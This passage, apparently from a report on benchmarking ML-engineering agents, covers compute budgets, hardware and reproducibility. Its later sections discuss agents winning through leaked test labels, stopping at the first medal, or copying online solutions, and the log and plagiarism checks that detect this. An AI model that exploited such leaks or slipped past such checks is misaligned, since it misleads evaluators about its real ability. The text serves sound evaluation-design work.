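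AutoScientists produced 2.3 times as many output tokens as Autoresearch, but that ratio leaves out part of the difference in token use. Its agents also processed a large amount of input, including the same material repeatedly.

These results show that AutoScientists makes better use of a fixed amount of GPU time, which is useful to a laboratory with one GPU and plenty of money for model calls. The results don't show that a team is better than a single agent with the same total budget. For $3,640, Autoresearch could have attempted every task four times and submitted the solution with the best validation score. This control would nearly match AutoScientists' spending on model calls, but it would need 576 GPU-hours instead of 144. Since no single control can match both amounts, the fairest approach is to run two, one matched on GPU time and the other on model spending.

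The unit matters just as much in a claim about speed. Gao and colleagues report that AutoScientists reached a target 1.9 times faster than Autoresearch on a separate task, improving the training of a small language model. Faster here means that it needed 34 experiments instead of 65. The figure does not include the time and money the agents spent discussing which experiments to run.

Using more GPUs can also shorten the wait while increasing the compute. AutoScientists averaged 9.7 minutes per experiment on this task with one GPU and 4.4 minutes with four. Four GPUs for 4.4 minutes is 17.6 GPU-minutes, 81% more than with one GPU. The GPUs sat idle for part of that time while the agents were thinking and writing code, but a company renting them would still pay for it.

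### Failed runs and the cost of repetition

Failed runs are easy to leave out of a budget because they have no score to report. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* counted them for AIDE running GPT-5-mini, which made ten two-hour runs at each of nine tabular contests. Of the 90 runs, 17 ended without a valid submission. Much of the waste came from repeated mistakes, because AIDE did not share a record of fixed errors between branches of its search tree. In 46% of its solutions, it hit a bug it had already hit in the same run.

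The researchers then added a shared list of known errors and their fixes. The share of solutions with repeated bugs fell to 7.8%, every run produced a valid submission, and the number of gold medals rose from 22 to 38. Here a gold medal means a score in the top 10% of the human leaderboard.

How much the list appears to help depends on whether failed runs are counted. Over all 90 runs, the gold rate rose from 24% to 42%, a gain of 18 percentage points. Counting only valid submissions, the original agent's rate would be 22 out of 73, or 30%, and the gain would shrink to 12 points. Ignoring failures makes an unreliable agent look better and gives too little credit to a change that makes it reliable. It also understates the time needed for each valid submission, which was about two and a half hours for the original agent (180 hours for 73 valid submissions).

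TML-bench has a milder version of this problem. Pinchuk reports the median of each model's first five successful runs, so a model that fails half the time can have the same median as one that always succeeds. The paper reports success rates separately, so readers can still see the difference. Comparing models with human experts is simpler if failed runs are ranked last on the leaderboard and included in the average, since human entrants who submit nothing don't win medals either.

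Repeating runs is expensive, which helps explain why many published comparisons use only one to three runs. A single pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours. With o1-preview in AIDE, it also took 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At the ledger's price of $1 per GPU-hour, three passes would cost $5,400 before any model calls. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* used over a thousand two-hour runs. Its researchers used only GPT-5-mini because they estimated that a frontier model, at about ten times the price per token, would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran seven frontier models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs lasting two to 12 hours each.

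Small tasks make repetition affordable. Running all of TML-bench cost Pinchuk about $10, because the datasets are small and no run lasts more than about 20 minutes. But the logs have no token counts, so they can't be used to work out which model gives the best results for the money. Short runs on small tables also don't test whether an agent can train a large neural network or recover from a mistake that took hours to discover. Developers with limited funds can compare versions of an agent by running a few small tasks many times, and save the full 24-hour runs for the version they plan to compare with people.

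## Matching the hardware and avoiding proprietary infrastructure

Two agents that each run for 24 hours can have very unequal compute budgets if their machines differ. Suppose an agent in the parcel contest has one GPU and each experiment takes 30 minutes, so it can run 48 experiments in a day. An agent with eight GPUs can run 384 if its scaffold keeps them all busy, or 768 if each GPU is also twice as fast.

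Extra hours don't help an agent train a model that is too big for the GPU's memory. In ordinary 32-bit training with Adam, a common optimiser, the GPU stores four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. Each number takes four bytes, so each parameter needs 16 bytes. A GPU with 24GB of memory can therefore hold at most 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 141GB about 8.8 billion, with no room left for the data. Engineers can train larger models by using less precise numbers or updating only a small part of the network, but this takes skill and can reduce accuracy.

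Hardware other than the GPU matters too. Decision-tree libraries often run on the CPU, so the number of CPU cores can matter more than the GPU in a contest on tabular data.

### MLE-bench's machine and Kaggle's

OpenAI recommends running MLE-bench on a machine with one 24GB A10 GPU, 36 processor cores and 440GB of RAM. Developers may use other hardware, but OpenAI asks them to report it. Chan and colleagues also want them to name the language model and scaffold, and to say whether the agent had internet access and whether its prompts contained any Kaggle solutions.

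Kaggle gives its users smaller GPUs. The RAPIDS documentation lists two T4s or one P100 among the current options, and each GPU has 16GB of memory. Access is free, but a 2023 University of Notre Dame course page, *CSE 40657/60657*, gives a limit of 30 hours a week, and O'Reilly's *Working and Learning with Kaggle Notebooks* gives a maximum of 12 hours per session. Kaggle may have changed these limits since. If they still apply, a 24-hour run would take two sessions and 80% of the weekly allowance.

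The 24 hours on an A10 are therefore more than a Kaggle user gets in a day, but much less than the same user can get over a whole contest. Eight weeks of the free allowance is 240 hours, or 480 GPU-hours for someone who always picks the two T4s. Many entrants also use their own hardware, which the leaderboard doesn't show. In some contests the final program must run on Kaggle's machines, which rules out solutions that need a much larger GPU for prediction.

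Anyone re-running an old notebook may have trouble finding the original GPU. Good First Issue's *Pytorch CUDA P100 GPU Incompatibility* (2026), a copy of a bug report from March, reports that the PyTorch version in Kaggle's software environment no longer supported the P100. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* explains how customers can move to another GPU, and the company has a similar notice for the T4. Researchers will often have to run the notebook on a newer GPU, and should then give the agent the same one.

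### AIRA2 and its eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a Meta agent that depends on parallel hardware. Eight workers, each a language-model agent with its own 141GB H200 GPU, write and test solutions at the same time. A central program stores all the solutions and their scores, and gives each free worker an earlier solution to improve or two to combine, so no GPU has to wait for the others to finish.

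The test covered 30 MLE-bench competitions (5 of low complexity, 20 medium and 5 high), with three 72-hour runs on each. The table shows the average percentile rank after 3, 24 and 72 hours, with the GPU-hours per competition in brackets. For example, eight GPUs running for 24 hours use 192 GPU-hours.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8 GPUs | 71.7% (24) | 81.5% (192) | 83.1% (576) |
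| Gemini 3 Pro, 8 GPUs | 59.9% (24) | 71.8% (192) | 76.0% (576) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 4 GPUs | 56.9% (12) | 71.2% (96) | 76.5% (288) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 1 GPU | 41.3% (3) | 56.8% (24) | 63.5% (72) |

The strongest rival, CobraAgent, used a mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash model and scored 72.7% in 24 hours on one GPU. AIRA2 scored 8.8 points higher in the same time, but used eight times as many GPU-hours.

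Hambardzumyan and colleagues' results don't support the caption to their main chart, where they state that AIRA2 surpasses the strongest baselines at 24 GPU-hours. After three hours on eight GPUs, AIRA2 scored 71.7%, one point below CobraAgent. The standard error on AIRA2's score is 3.5 points, so this is a tie, and elsewhere they describe it as "matching" the baselines. AIRA2 compares less well on medals, which it won in 54.4% of runs at 24 GPU-hours, against 78.9% for CobraAgent. Even 576 GPU-hours raised its rate only to 76.7%. But AIRA2 won gold more often at 24 GPU-hours, in 28.9% of runs against 16.7%, so which agent looks better depends on the measure.

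The single-GPU version is the fairest test of AIRA2's design, because most of its rivals used one GPU. It scored 56.8% in 24 hours. MARS scored 60.4% and another agent, MLEvolve, scored 64.1%, each with the same language model and one GPU. AIRA2 was at a disadvantage because it reserved 20% of the training data for scoring and choosing solutions, and its gap to MARS is within the noise. Still, these results don't suggest that AIRA2 would lead on equal hardware. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it for large amounts of compute and that it may be a poor choice for a single GPU.

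Extra compute also helped much more in some competitions than in others. In a contest on reading chemical structures from images, AIRA2 with Gemini 3 Pro and eight GPUs rose from the 20th percentile after three hours to the 58th after 24 and the 69th after 72. In a contest on identifying who wrote a horror story, it reached the 97th percentile after three hours and gained only one point after that. In one on detecting toxic comments, it stayed at the 8th percentile throughout. Unequal hardware therefore distorts a comparison most when the benchmark contains many tasks where extra compute greatly improves results.

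### What equal GPU-hours leave unmatched

Matching GPU-hours is much better than matching hours alone, but the same total can produce different results depending on how an agent spends it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to AIRA2's scores with Gemini 3 Pro. For N GPUs running for t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

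with logarithms to base 10. Both logarithms grow quickly at first and then slowly, so a fixed budget goes furthest when an agent splits it between more GPUs and more time. With 24 GPU-hours, the formula gives 57.4% for one GPU running for 24 hours, 59.6% for eight running for three hours and 61.0% for four running for six hours. The actual scores for the first two were 56.8% and 59.9%.

The advantage of working in parallel seems to grow with the budget. At 144 GPU-hours, runs on eight GPUs scored 7.5 points higher than runs on one GPU and finished in 18 hours instead of six days. The formula describes one agent with one language model, so a researcher can't use it to adjust the scores of other agents.

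GPU-hours also don't account for differences in speed between GPUs. A researcher can estimate a rough conversion ratio by timing the same training job on both machines. If the job takes 60 minutes on an A10 and 10 on an H200, an hour on the H200 is equivalent to about six on the A10 for that kind of job. The ratio would be different for large and small neural networks, and it couldn't be measured for a network that doesn't fit in the A10's memory.

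Dividing a budget among more GPUs also shortens the longest experiment each can run. A worker with one GPU for three hours can't finish training a network that takes ten hours, although a single GPU running for 24 hours could train it twice.

GPU-hours also leave out processor cores and ordinary memory. AIRA2's eight workers had 96 cores and 960GB of memory in total, more than twice what MLE-bench recommends, but each worker had only a third of the recommended cores and about a quarter of the memory. GPU-hours don't count model calls either, and eight workers can make far more of them in an hour than one.

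The simplest solution is to run both agents on identical machines, with the same number of GPUs and the same deadline. If an agent needs several GPUs to work well, its developers should also report a single-GPU result, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. Experts recruited for a study should have the same machine as the agent.

### When extra hardware makes no difference

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold with three GPU setups. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 and 10.2% with two. The standard errors were 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so the results are indistinguishable.

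Hardware may still matter on MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. The agents they tested also didn't plan for the limits of their machines. Some ran commands that overloaded the memory or disk and ended the run early, and the agents rarely considered how long their code would take. GPT-4o's similar result without a GPU suggests that it won most of its medals in contests where a simple model was enough.

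AIRA2 gained 15 points at 24 hours when it went from one GPU to eight, partly because its scaffold assigns the GPUs instead of relying on the language model to use them. Sharing results between workers was also important, since without it the seven extra GPUs saved time but added little to the final score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested an eight-GPU version that ran workers from scratch every time and kept the best solution. It scored 64.0% after 24 hours and 65.2% after 72, while a single GPU with the full search reached 63.5% after 72.

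A test on two machines therefore measures how well a particular agent uses hardware, and the result can change with a different language model or scaffold. To show that a better machine gave them no advantage over their rivals, developers need to run their own agent on the smaller machine rather than cite the 2024 experiment.

### Published entries on different machines

Few developers have used the recommended machine. The table shows the set-ups of several published agents, mostly from a comparison in Chen and colleagues' paper on MARS. MARS+ is a larger version of MARS that runs two searches at once.

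| Agent | GPUs | Processor cores | Memory | Time limit | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench's recommendation | one A10 | 36 | 440GB | 24 h | |
| R&D-Agent | one V100 | 12 | 220GB | 12 h | |
| Famou-Agent | one A800 | 64 | 500GB | 24 h | expert knowledge base |
| Leeroo | one H100 | 24 | 150GB | 24 h | several knowledge sources |
| ML-Master 2.0 | two RTX 4090 | 36 | 252GB | 24 h | lessons from 407 competitions |
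| MARS | one A100 | 12 | 220GB | 24 h | |
| MARS+ | two H100 | 48 | 220GB | 24 h | |
| AIRA2 | eight H200 | 96 | 960GB | up to 72 h | |

This table omits some differences. Famou-Agent lists a single GPU but evaluates its solutions in parallel on distributed machines, so its total compute is unclear. Leeroo stops as soon as MLE-bench's grading program awards it a medal. An agent working on a new problem couldn't do that, because the program needs the test answers.

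*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0's test environment as almost the same as the one MLE-bench requires. Its two RTX 4090s each have 24GB of memory, like the A10, but using two GPUs doubles the GPU-hours to 48 per competition. The paper compares ML-Master 2.0 with scores copied from the leaderboard because running the other agents would have cost too much.

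The bigger departure is that ML-Master 2.0 prepared for the test by working on 407 other Kaggle competitions and saving general lessons from them. When Zhu and colleagues removed those lessons in a single run on MLE-bench Lite, the agent won medals in 12 of the 22 competitions, compared with 16 when it had them. Human experts also bring experience from earlier contests, so the preparation is a legitimate part of the system. But ML-Master 2.0's lead over another agent could be attributed to the way it searches for solutions only if the other agent had the same preparation.

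Chen and colleagues handle these differences well by dividing their results into those copied from the official leaderboard and those from runs in their own environment. The second group is a matched comparison of MARS, AIDE and AIRA-dojo, so MARS's large lead there is good evidence for its scaffold.

The copied scores support much weaker conclusions. ML-Master 2.0 has a medal rate of 56.4% and MARS 56.0%, but they used different GPUs, language models and preparation, so the near-tie doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. MARS+ has the highest rate in the comparison, at 62.7%, but its 6.7-point lead over MARS could come from the second search, the second GPU or the faster hardware. Running ordinary MARS on one H100 would help separate these causes.

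When developers of a new agent re-run its rivals, they usually choose the rivals' settings themselves and may set them up poorly. They can reduce this risk by asking the rivals' developers to check the settings beforehand. They also need the rivals' code. AIDE and AIRA-dojo are open source, but Chen and colleagues could only copy the scores of the closed systems.

In *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, Stocker (2026) reports that OpenAI, which maintains the leaderboard, temporarily stopped accepting new entries, partly to make results more comparable and reduce the effect of different experimental set-ups.

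### Making a result repeatable elsewhere

A result is more convincing if people outside the laboratory can repeat it, and hardware is often the easiest part to obtain. The cloud provider Koyeb advertises H200s in sets of two, four and eight in its *Changelog #108*, so anyone can rent a machine like AIRA2's, though paying for it is harder. Three 72-hour runs on each of 30 competitions take 51,840 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, which would cost about $156,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. A single 24-hour pass with the four-GPU version would take 2,880 GPU-hours, or $8,640. Developers of expensive agents should publish a result on this smaller scale so that others can afford to check it.

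Developers should also release a container image of the agent's software. MLE-bench provides a base image, and AIRA2's workers use a published one called Superimage. A container doesn't include the GPU, and the P100 problem on Kaggle shows that a library can stop supporting an old GPU. Developers should therefore record the GPU model and driver version along with the image.

The code that launches the experiments can also depend on one laboratory's infrastructure. Chan and colleagues released the benchmark, its grader and the agents they tested, but left out the program that ran the agents at scale because it was specific to OpenAI's systems. The omission matters little, since other researchers can launch the same agents in their own way. An agent that relies on a company's private knowledge base or internal language model is much harder to reproduce, because outsiders have no equivalent.

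As of April 2026, only three of the top ten entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard had public source code: LoongFlow, MLEvolve and Leeroo. Of all 26 entries, 14 had public code, but six of those were OpenAI's own 2024 runs, which used existing open scaffolds. Of the 20 entries from other developers, eight had public code.

All 26 entries came with grading reports, which show how the agent scored in each competition. Readers can check a medal rate from these reports, but they need the final code and the logs to see how the agent reached its solutions. Ovcharenko and colleagues complain that several recent systems release neither. Chen and colleagues published MARS's prompts, the code it generated and records of its runs. The code lets an outsider retrain a winning solution and check its score without paying for another search.

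Even with the scaffold's code, other researchers can't repeat a result if the language model has changed. Four of the six leaderboard entries from 2024 specify a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Many later entries give only a general name, such as GPT-5, or a preview version that the provider may withdraw. Developers should report the exact version, the dates of the runs, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

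An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids this problem because the provider can't change or withdraw a saved copy. Open-weight models used to be too weak for this purpose. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B won medals in 3.0% of attempts using AIDE, compared with 16.9% for o1-preview. Since then, ML-Master 2.0 and ScienceFlow have achieved some of the best results of their time with open DeepSeek models. But the April leaderboard listed no public source code for ML-Master 2.0, and MLEvolve had open code but used a closed Gemini model, so an outsider would have had trouble repeating either result exactly.

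Developers who prefer a closed model can run the same scaffold with an open-weight one and report both scores. If the closed model wins medals in 70% of attempts and the open one in 62%, other researchers can check the 62% result for as long as they have the weights and a suitable machine. Comparing the two scores also shows how much of the result depends on the closed model.

Switching models can require extra code. Stocker ran R&D-Agent with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and had to add code to repair badly formatted replies and detect stalled calls. Without such changes, an open model may score poorly because it doesn't fit the scaffold, and that score would be weak evidence of its ability to do data science. Stocker also used the model through Google's online service, although the aim was a system that small companies could run themselves. A run on a saved copy of the weights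 would be easier for others to repeat.

### What a closed system can still show

Closed systems belong in these comparisons because they may be the strongest available. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised AIRA2's percentile rank by 9.7 points at 24 hours, with no change to the scaffold or hardware. A study limited to open models could badly underestimate what agents can do. A company choosing a service may also care more about how well it works today than about whether a university could rebuild it.

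A closed system can support a claim such as "Between 3 and 10 November, this version of the service, with one A100 and 24 hours per task, won medals in 70% of attempts at these competitions." Independent evaluators can check much of this without seeing the scaffold, by running the service on a private dataset, setting the time limit and grading the predictions. The developers can also release the pipelines the agent wrote, since these are ordinary programs that run without the agent.

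Claims about why a closed system works are much harder to support. Stocker points out that without documentation, readers can't tell whether a high score comes from the agent's architecture, undisclosed engineering or proprietary data. One leaderboard entry, Neo, won medals in 34.2% of attempts with 36 hours per competition and an undisclosed language model. Its grading reports support the medal rate, but nobody outside the company can work out how much the scaffold, the model and the extra 12 hours each contributed.

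## Keeping solutions and test answers away from the agent

Even with the right hardware and budget, an agent can win unfairly if it gets the test answers or somebody else's solution. This can happen in four ways, which the table illustrates with the invented parcel contest.

| Problem | Example | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed test labels | A file in the agent's folder lists the test parcels' arrival times | Inspect everything the agent can open |
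| Faulty pipeline | The model uses refunds that the company pays only after a late delivery | Ask when each input becomes known |
| Retrieved solution | The agent finds the winner's write-up online or in its stored notes | Read the logs and the notes, and compare the agent's code with public solutions |
| Contaminated language model | The language model trained on the winner's write-up | Test the agent on contests that ended after the model's training |

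Fixing one problem can leave the others in place. Cutting off the internet, for example, doesn't remove a write-up from the language model's training data.

### Test answers in the task's files

MLE-bench's maintainers publish a list of known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. In four, the agent's files reveal all or nearly all of the test answers. The others have problems such as missing data, or a leaderboard so crowded that the top score is barely better than the median.

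At least three of the four leaks arose because the benchmark makes new test sets from data that Kaggle released for training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* describes a contest to recognise gestures in video, where every test file still contained the correct sequence of gestures. In the contest on kidney images, each test image came with an extra file that Kaggle's entrants never received. The fourth leak is in a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. One column gives the username of the person who sent the pizza, if known, so a name there means the request succeeded.

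An agent that exploited all four leaks could raise its medal rate by up to 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points. This is more than the 4.9-point gap between MLEvolve (61.3%) and ML-Master 2.0 (56.4%) on the leaderboard. The maintainers have postponed repairs so that existing results stay valid, and they ask developers to keep including the faulty competitions. Readers can use the published grading reports to recalculate a medal rate without those competitions.

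*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* repaired three of the leaks and also fixed a chemistry contest in which the agent lacked the structures of the test molecules. These repairs changed only the files given to the agent, so the test examples and answers stayed the same. Other developers could make the same repairs and report scores on both versions.

To find such leaks, a researcher should first compare the agent's files with those the original entrants received, then train a small model on each column alone and investigate any column that predicts the answer almost perfectly. This second check would have exposed the pizza leak. A near-perfect test score is also suspicious if the human winner's score was far from perfect.

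Automatic scans can help, but someone has to read the results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, searches the agent's files, model calls and event log for signs of leaked answers. Across seven tasks, the scan produced 348 warnings, and a human reader found that none was a real leak. Some came from agents using the phrase "ground truth" for test cases they had invented. Although the scan was deliberately oversensitive, a search for suspicious phrases could easily miss the pizza column, because its name looks harmless.

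### The "known leakage" column

MLE-bench's leaderboard has a column for known leakage, which the maintainers mark when developers disclose that their agent uses leaked test labels. In a version from early 2026, the two marked entries, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), had the highest scores. Without them, MLEvolve and PiEvolve tie for first at 61.3%, so the best score falls by about 16 points. The difference is largest in the high-complexity competitions, where Disarray won medals in 71.1% of attempts and no other entry exceeded 42.2%.

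An entry with no mark in this column may still have used test feedback. Leeroo has no mark, but it stops at the first medal, which is a mild form of oracle selection. The column also gives developers a reason to disclose less, since they get a mark if they admit to using test feedback but not if they publish nothing.

Some entries come with an explicit statement that the agent had no access to the test set. In a May 2026 request to join the leaderboard, Orze (2026), an open-source agent project, reported medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite, a rate of 90.9% and the same as Disarray's on those competitions. The project described the result as "a clean run with no test-set access". Outsiders can inspect Orze's code, but they would also need logs from the run to confirm the statement.

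It is easier to prevent the agent from seeing the answers than to detect that it has seen them. The researcher can keep the answers on a separate machine and grade the agent's final file only after the run has ended.

### Pipelines that learn from unavailable information

A faulty pipeline trains on information that it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. In the parcel contest, a column of refunds would predict lateness very well. If the test file also includes that column, the test score will be excellent, so even a completely private test set won't reveal the mistake.

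*LeakBench* (2026) examines this problem in agents that build clinical prediction models. It concludes that an agent choosing its own input features and evaluation method can reintroduce classic errors while improving the score it was asked to maximise. It also reports that, in small experiments, automatic feedback had some success in correcting an agent's stated choices.

If the test data lack the information, the same kind of fault hurts the agent instead. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will use and produce. Meter readings and customer data arrive two days late in this contest, but one run of an agent used averages of readings up to two hours before each forecast. These averages were available in the historical data, where the agent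 measured a validation error of 29.24. They were missing during the test, so the program replaced them with zeros and the error rose to 234.15.

In another run, the agent had advice that included matching its inputs to the delay. Its validation error was slightly worse, at 31.91, but its test error was only 57.12. The average test error over six runs was 228 without the advice and 64.8 with it.

A researcher can catch both versions of the fault by listing when each input becomes known, then replaying the test in time order using only the inputs available at each point. A large gap between validation and test scores is a warning sign, though overfitting to the validation data can also cause one. The program that detects leakage in human notebooks could also check an agent's code, but it can't determine facts such as when a company pays its refunds.

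Sometimes the benchmark's own split leaks information about the test set. In MLE-bench's speech-recognition contest, some people speak in both the training and test recordings, so a model can benefit from learning their voices. Keeping all of each speaker's recordings on the same side of the split prevents this.

### Solutions found online

MLE-bench forbids agents from looking up solutions, and Chan and colleagues provide two tools to detect cheating. One uses GPT-4o to search the agent's logs for predictions written without a model, calls to another language model and attempts to reach unauthorised resources. The other uses Dolos, a source-code plagiarism detector, to compare the agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the same competition. An attempt whose code is more than 60% similar to any of these notebooks is disqualified and flagged for review. In their 2024 experiments, Chan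 and colleagues checked every medal-winning submission for plagiarism and found none. They also inspected the violations the log tool flagged and found no real rule-breaking.

The plagiarism check detects copied code but not copied ideas. Suppose the winner of the parcel contest discovered that the number of parcels on each driver's van strongly predicts lateness. An agent that read about this in a discussion post and wrote its own code would pass the check, even if it won only because of that idea. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect. The check can also miss code that the winner published elsewhere, such as on GitHub.

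A stronger check would add the winners' code to the comparison and have a specialist compare the agent's main ideas with the winning write-ups. Similar ideas would be a good reason to search the agent's logs for their source, but they wouldn't prove copying, since competitors often reach the same solution independently.

Some agents search the web as they work. Jin and colleagues point out that the papers on two of them, MARS and MLE-STAR, do not report excluding material about the task being tested from those searches. MARS's large lead over AIDE on matched hardware could therefore come partly from what it found online. Running MARS without web search would show whether it does.

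An agent's stored notes can contain solutions too. Some developers build a knowledge base from competition write-ups and exclude the test competitions by name, but this can leave in later contests from the same series. Jin and colleagues give the example of two Kaggle contests on solving olympiad mathematics problems with AI. A gold-medal notebook from the second reuses code from the first contest's winning solution. An agent tested on the first contest could therefore learn that contest's winning solution from notes on the second.

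### When learning from earlier competitions is legitimate

An agent may fairly learn from past competitions, as human experts do, provided it could also have had those lessons when facing a new task.

Jin and colleagues propose letting an agent learn from any competition that the test competition could not have influenced. They grouped 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 domains, kept one from each domain for testing and had a language model write advice based on the other 148. Most of the advice describes a condition, what to do when it holds and why. While writing the advice, the model could open web pages linked from the write-ups, but Jin and colleagues blocked 1,985 URL patterns connected to the test competitions. The agent had no web search during testing.

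The advice raised the agent's average score from 0.302 to 0.676. On this scale, 0 is the worst result on a task by any of the three main versions of the agent, and 1 is the best. Because the scale is relative, accuracy didn't necessarily double even though the score more than doubled. Results improved on all 12 tasks, and the improvement was statistically significant on 11.

The runs with advice also lasted longer, averaging 292 minutes compared with 228. But after 80 minutes they had matched the final validation score of the runs without advice, so the extra time can't explain the whole gain. The agent opened the full text of a stored lesson in only 19 of 72 runs. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a general summary for each domain and short descriptions of the lessons, which every run received at the start. This is good evidence that the agent was applying general lessons rather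 than copying a solution.

The rule works for comparing agents with each other, but a comparison with the original human entrants needs a stricter one. The rule allows lessons from later competitions, as long as the test competition didn't influence them, but people who entered in 2022 couldn't have learned from a contest held in 2025. When agents are compared with those entrants, their notes should come only from competitions that ended before the test competition closed.

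### HASTE and the value of a second attempt

In *Why Solve It Twice?*, Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026) report an especially large gain from accumulated lessons. Their agent, HASTE, writes notes on what worked and what failed in each competition it attempts. It sorts these notes, called skills, into those for all tasks, those for one domain such as images or text, and those for a single competition. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 12 hours per competition, HASTE won medals in 9 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite (40.9%) on its first attempts. After accumulating more skills, it won medals in 17 (77.3%).

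The gain includes the benefit of a second attempt. HASTE retried only the 13 competitions in which it had won no medal, and won medals in eight of them. It kept its nine earlier medals, some of which it might have lost by chance if it had repeated those competitions too. The choice of which competitions to repeat also depended on medal results, which come from the test answers. If second attempts with no additional skills had won medals in four of the 13, for example, the total would still have risen from nine to 13 of 22, or 59.1%.

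Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that luck played a part. HASTE failed on its first attempt at a contest on detecting eye disease, when it had 34 skills, and won gold on its second, when it had 55. But it also won gold when they ran it on the same contest with no skills.

The 40.9% result did not quite come from a cold start either, because HASTE accumulated skills as it worked through the benchmark and already had between 5 and 59 of them when it made its first attempts. In the two contests on text normalisation, it failed with 50 skills and won bronze with 65 and 72.

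For the second attempts, Kim and colleagues withheld the skills specific to each competition to measure transfer between tasks. Some leakage may remain, because HASTE can turn a lesson from one competition into a general skill, and the paper describes no step that removes general skills learned from the first attempt at the same competition.

Kim and colleagues also compared three ways of using the stored skills in eight competitions. HASTE won medals in all eight when it loaded only the relevant skills, in five when it loaded all 159, and in five when it loaded none. But the relevant skills included notes from earlier work on the same competition, so this experiment doesn't measure transfer to new tasks. The scores with relevant skills also match HASTE's main results to three decimal places in all eight, which suggests that Kim and colleagues reused those runs. If so, the eight medals were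 guaranteed, because HASTE had already won one in each of these competitions.

The results are compatible with a benefit from accumulated skills, but they don't establish how large it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they need repeated runs and a test on held-out competitions. A better experiment would freeze the skills, then run HASTE on new competitions with and without the skills, allowing the same number of attempts in each case. It should also count the cost of developing the skills. Jin and colleagues spent $903 on model calls to write their advice, which is a small expense if a company uses the advice on hundreds of tasks but a large one for a single contest.

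### Contamination of the language model

Chan and colleagues tested for contamination in two ways in 2024. They first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model (the version before training as an assistant) was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and tends to give higher probabilities to text that it saw in training. For a document of n tokens, they defined familiarity as

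F = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They averaged this over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually write-ups by winners. Familiarity had no correlation with the agent's score.

The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence against contamination. The most familiar competitions may also be the most popular, where medals are harder to win, and this could hide a benefit from having seen the solutions. Text can also have a high average probability because it is easy to predict, not because the model has memorised it.

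For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and other unnecessary details. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones, with standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points. The difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2.2 to 2.4 points. The test therefore rules out a large effect of the wording, but recognising the competition could still have accounted for up to about a quarter of the medals.

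A model could also recognise the competition from its data, even if the description is disguised. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could continue the table of Titanic passengers from a well-known Kaggle contest when given the first few rows. A more thorough disguise would change the names of files and columns too. The researcher could then test it by asking the model to identify the competition. *AppSci-Bench* similarly checks, before any scored run, that the agent doesn't recognise the source benchmark.

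Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models, and their results are weak evidence about today's agents, because current language models are far more capable than GPT-4o and their developers have had two more years of Kaggle write-ups to train them on.

In a more recent study, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examine SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. They focus on a reported gap in how well models can name the file that contains a bug, which could be a sign of memorisation. Their method compares the benchmark's tasks with matched tasks from the same software projects, and screens both groups for prompts that give the answer away. They argue that stronger claims of contamination are not warranted without such controls.

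Researchers could adapt this design to data science by comparing old and new contests of the same type and using AutoML as a control. AutoML has no language model, so it can't have been trained on the old solutions. Suppose an agent beats 85% of human entries in old contests and 70% in new ones. The drop might occur because the new contests are harder. But if AutoML drops only from 60% to 55%, the agent's lead has shrunk from 25 points to 15, and contamination becomes a plausible explanation for the agent's larger drop.

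### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New private test data | Memorised or published test answers | Known winning strategies | Collecting and labelling data |
| Contests after the training cutoff | Contamination from the contest's solutions | Solutions found by searching | Few contests, which soon become too old |
| Live entry | Published winning solutions and test answers | Code shared during the contest | Months of waiting |
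| Restricted internet access | Solutions found by searching | Everything in the language model or its notes | Loss of useful tools and documentation |

When a benchmark creates a new test set by splitting old public data again, the language model may already have seen every answer. For the parcel contest, the company could avoid this by supplying deliveries from the following year. The old leaderboard would then no longer apply, so the researcher would have to re-run the human notebooks on the new data or recruit experts.

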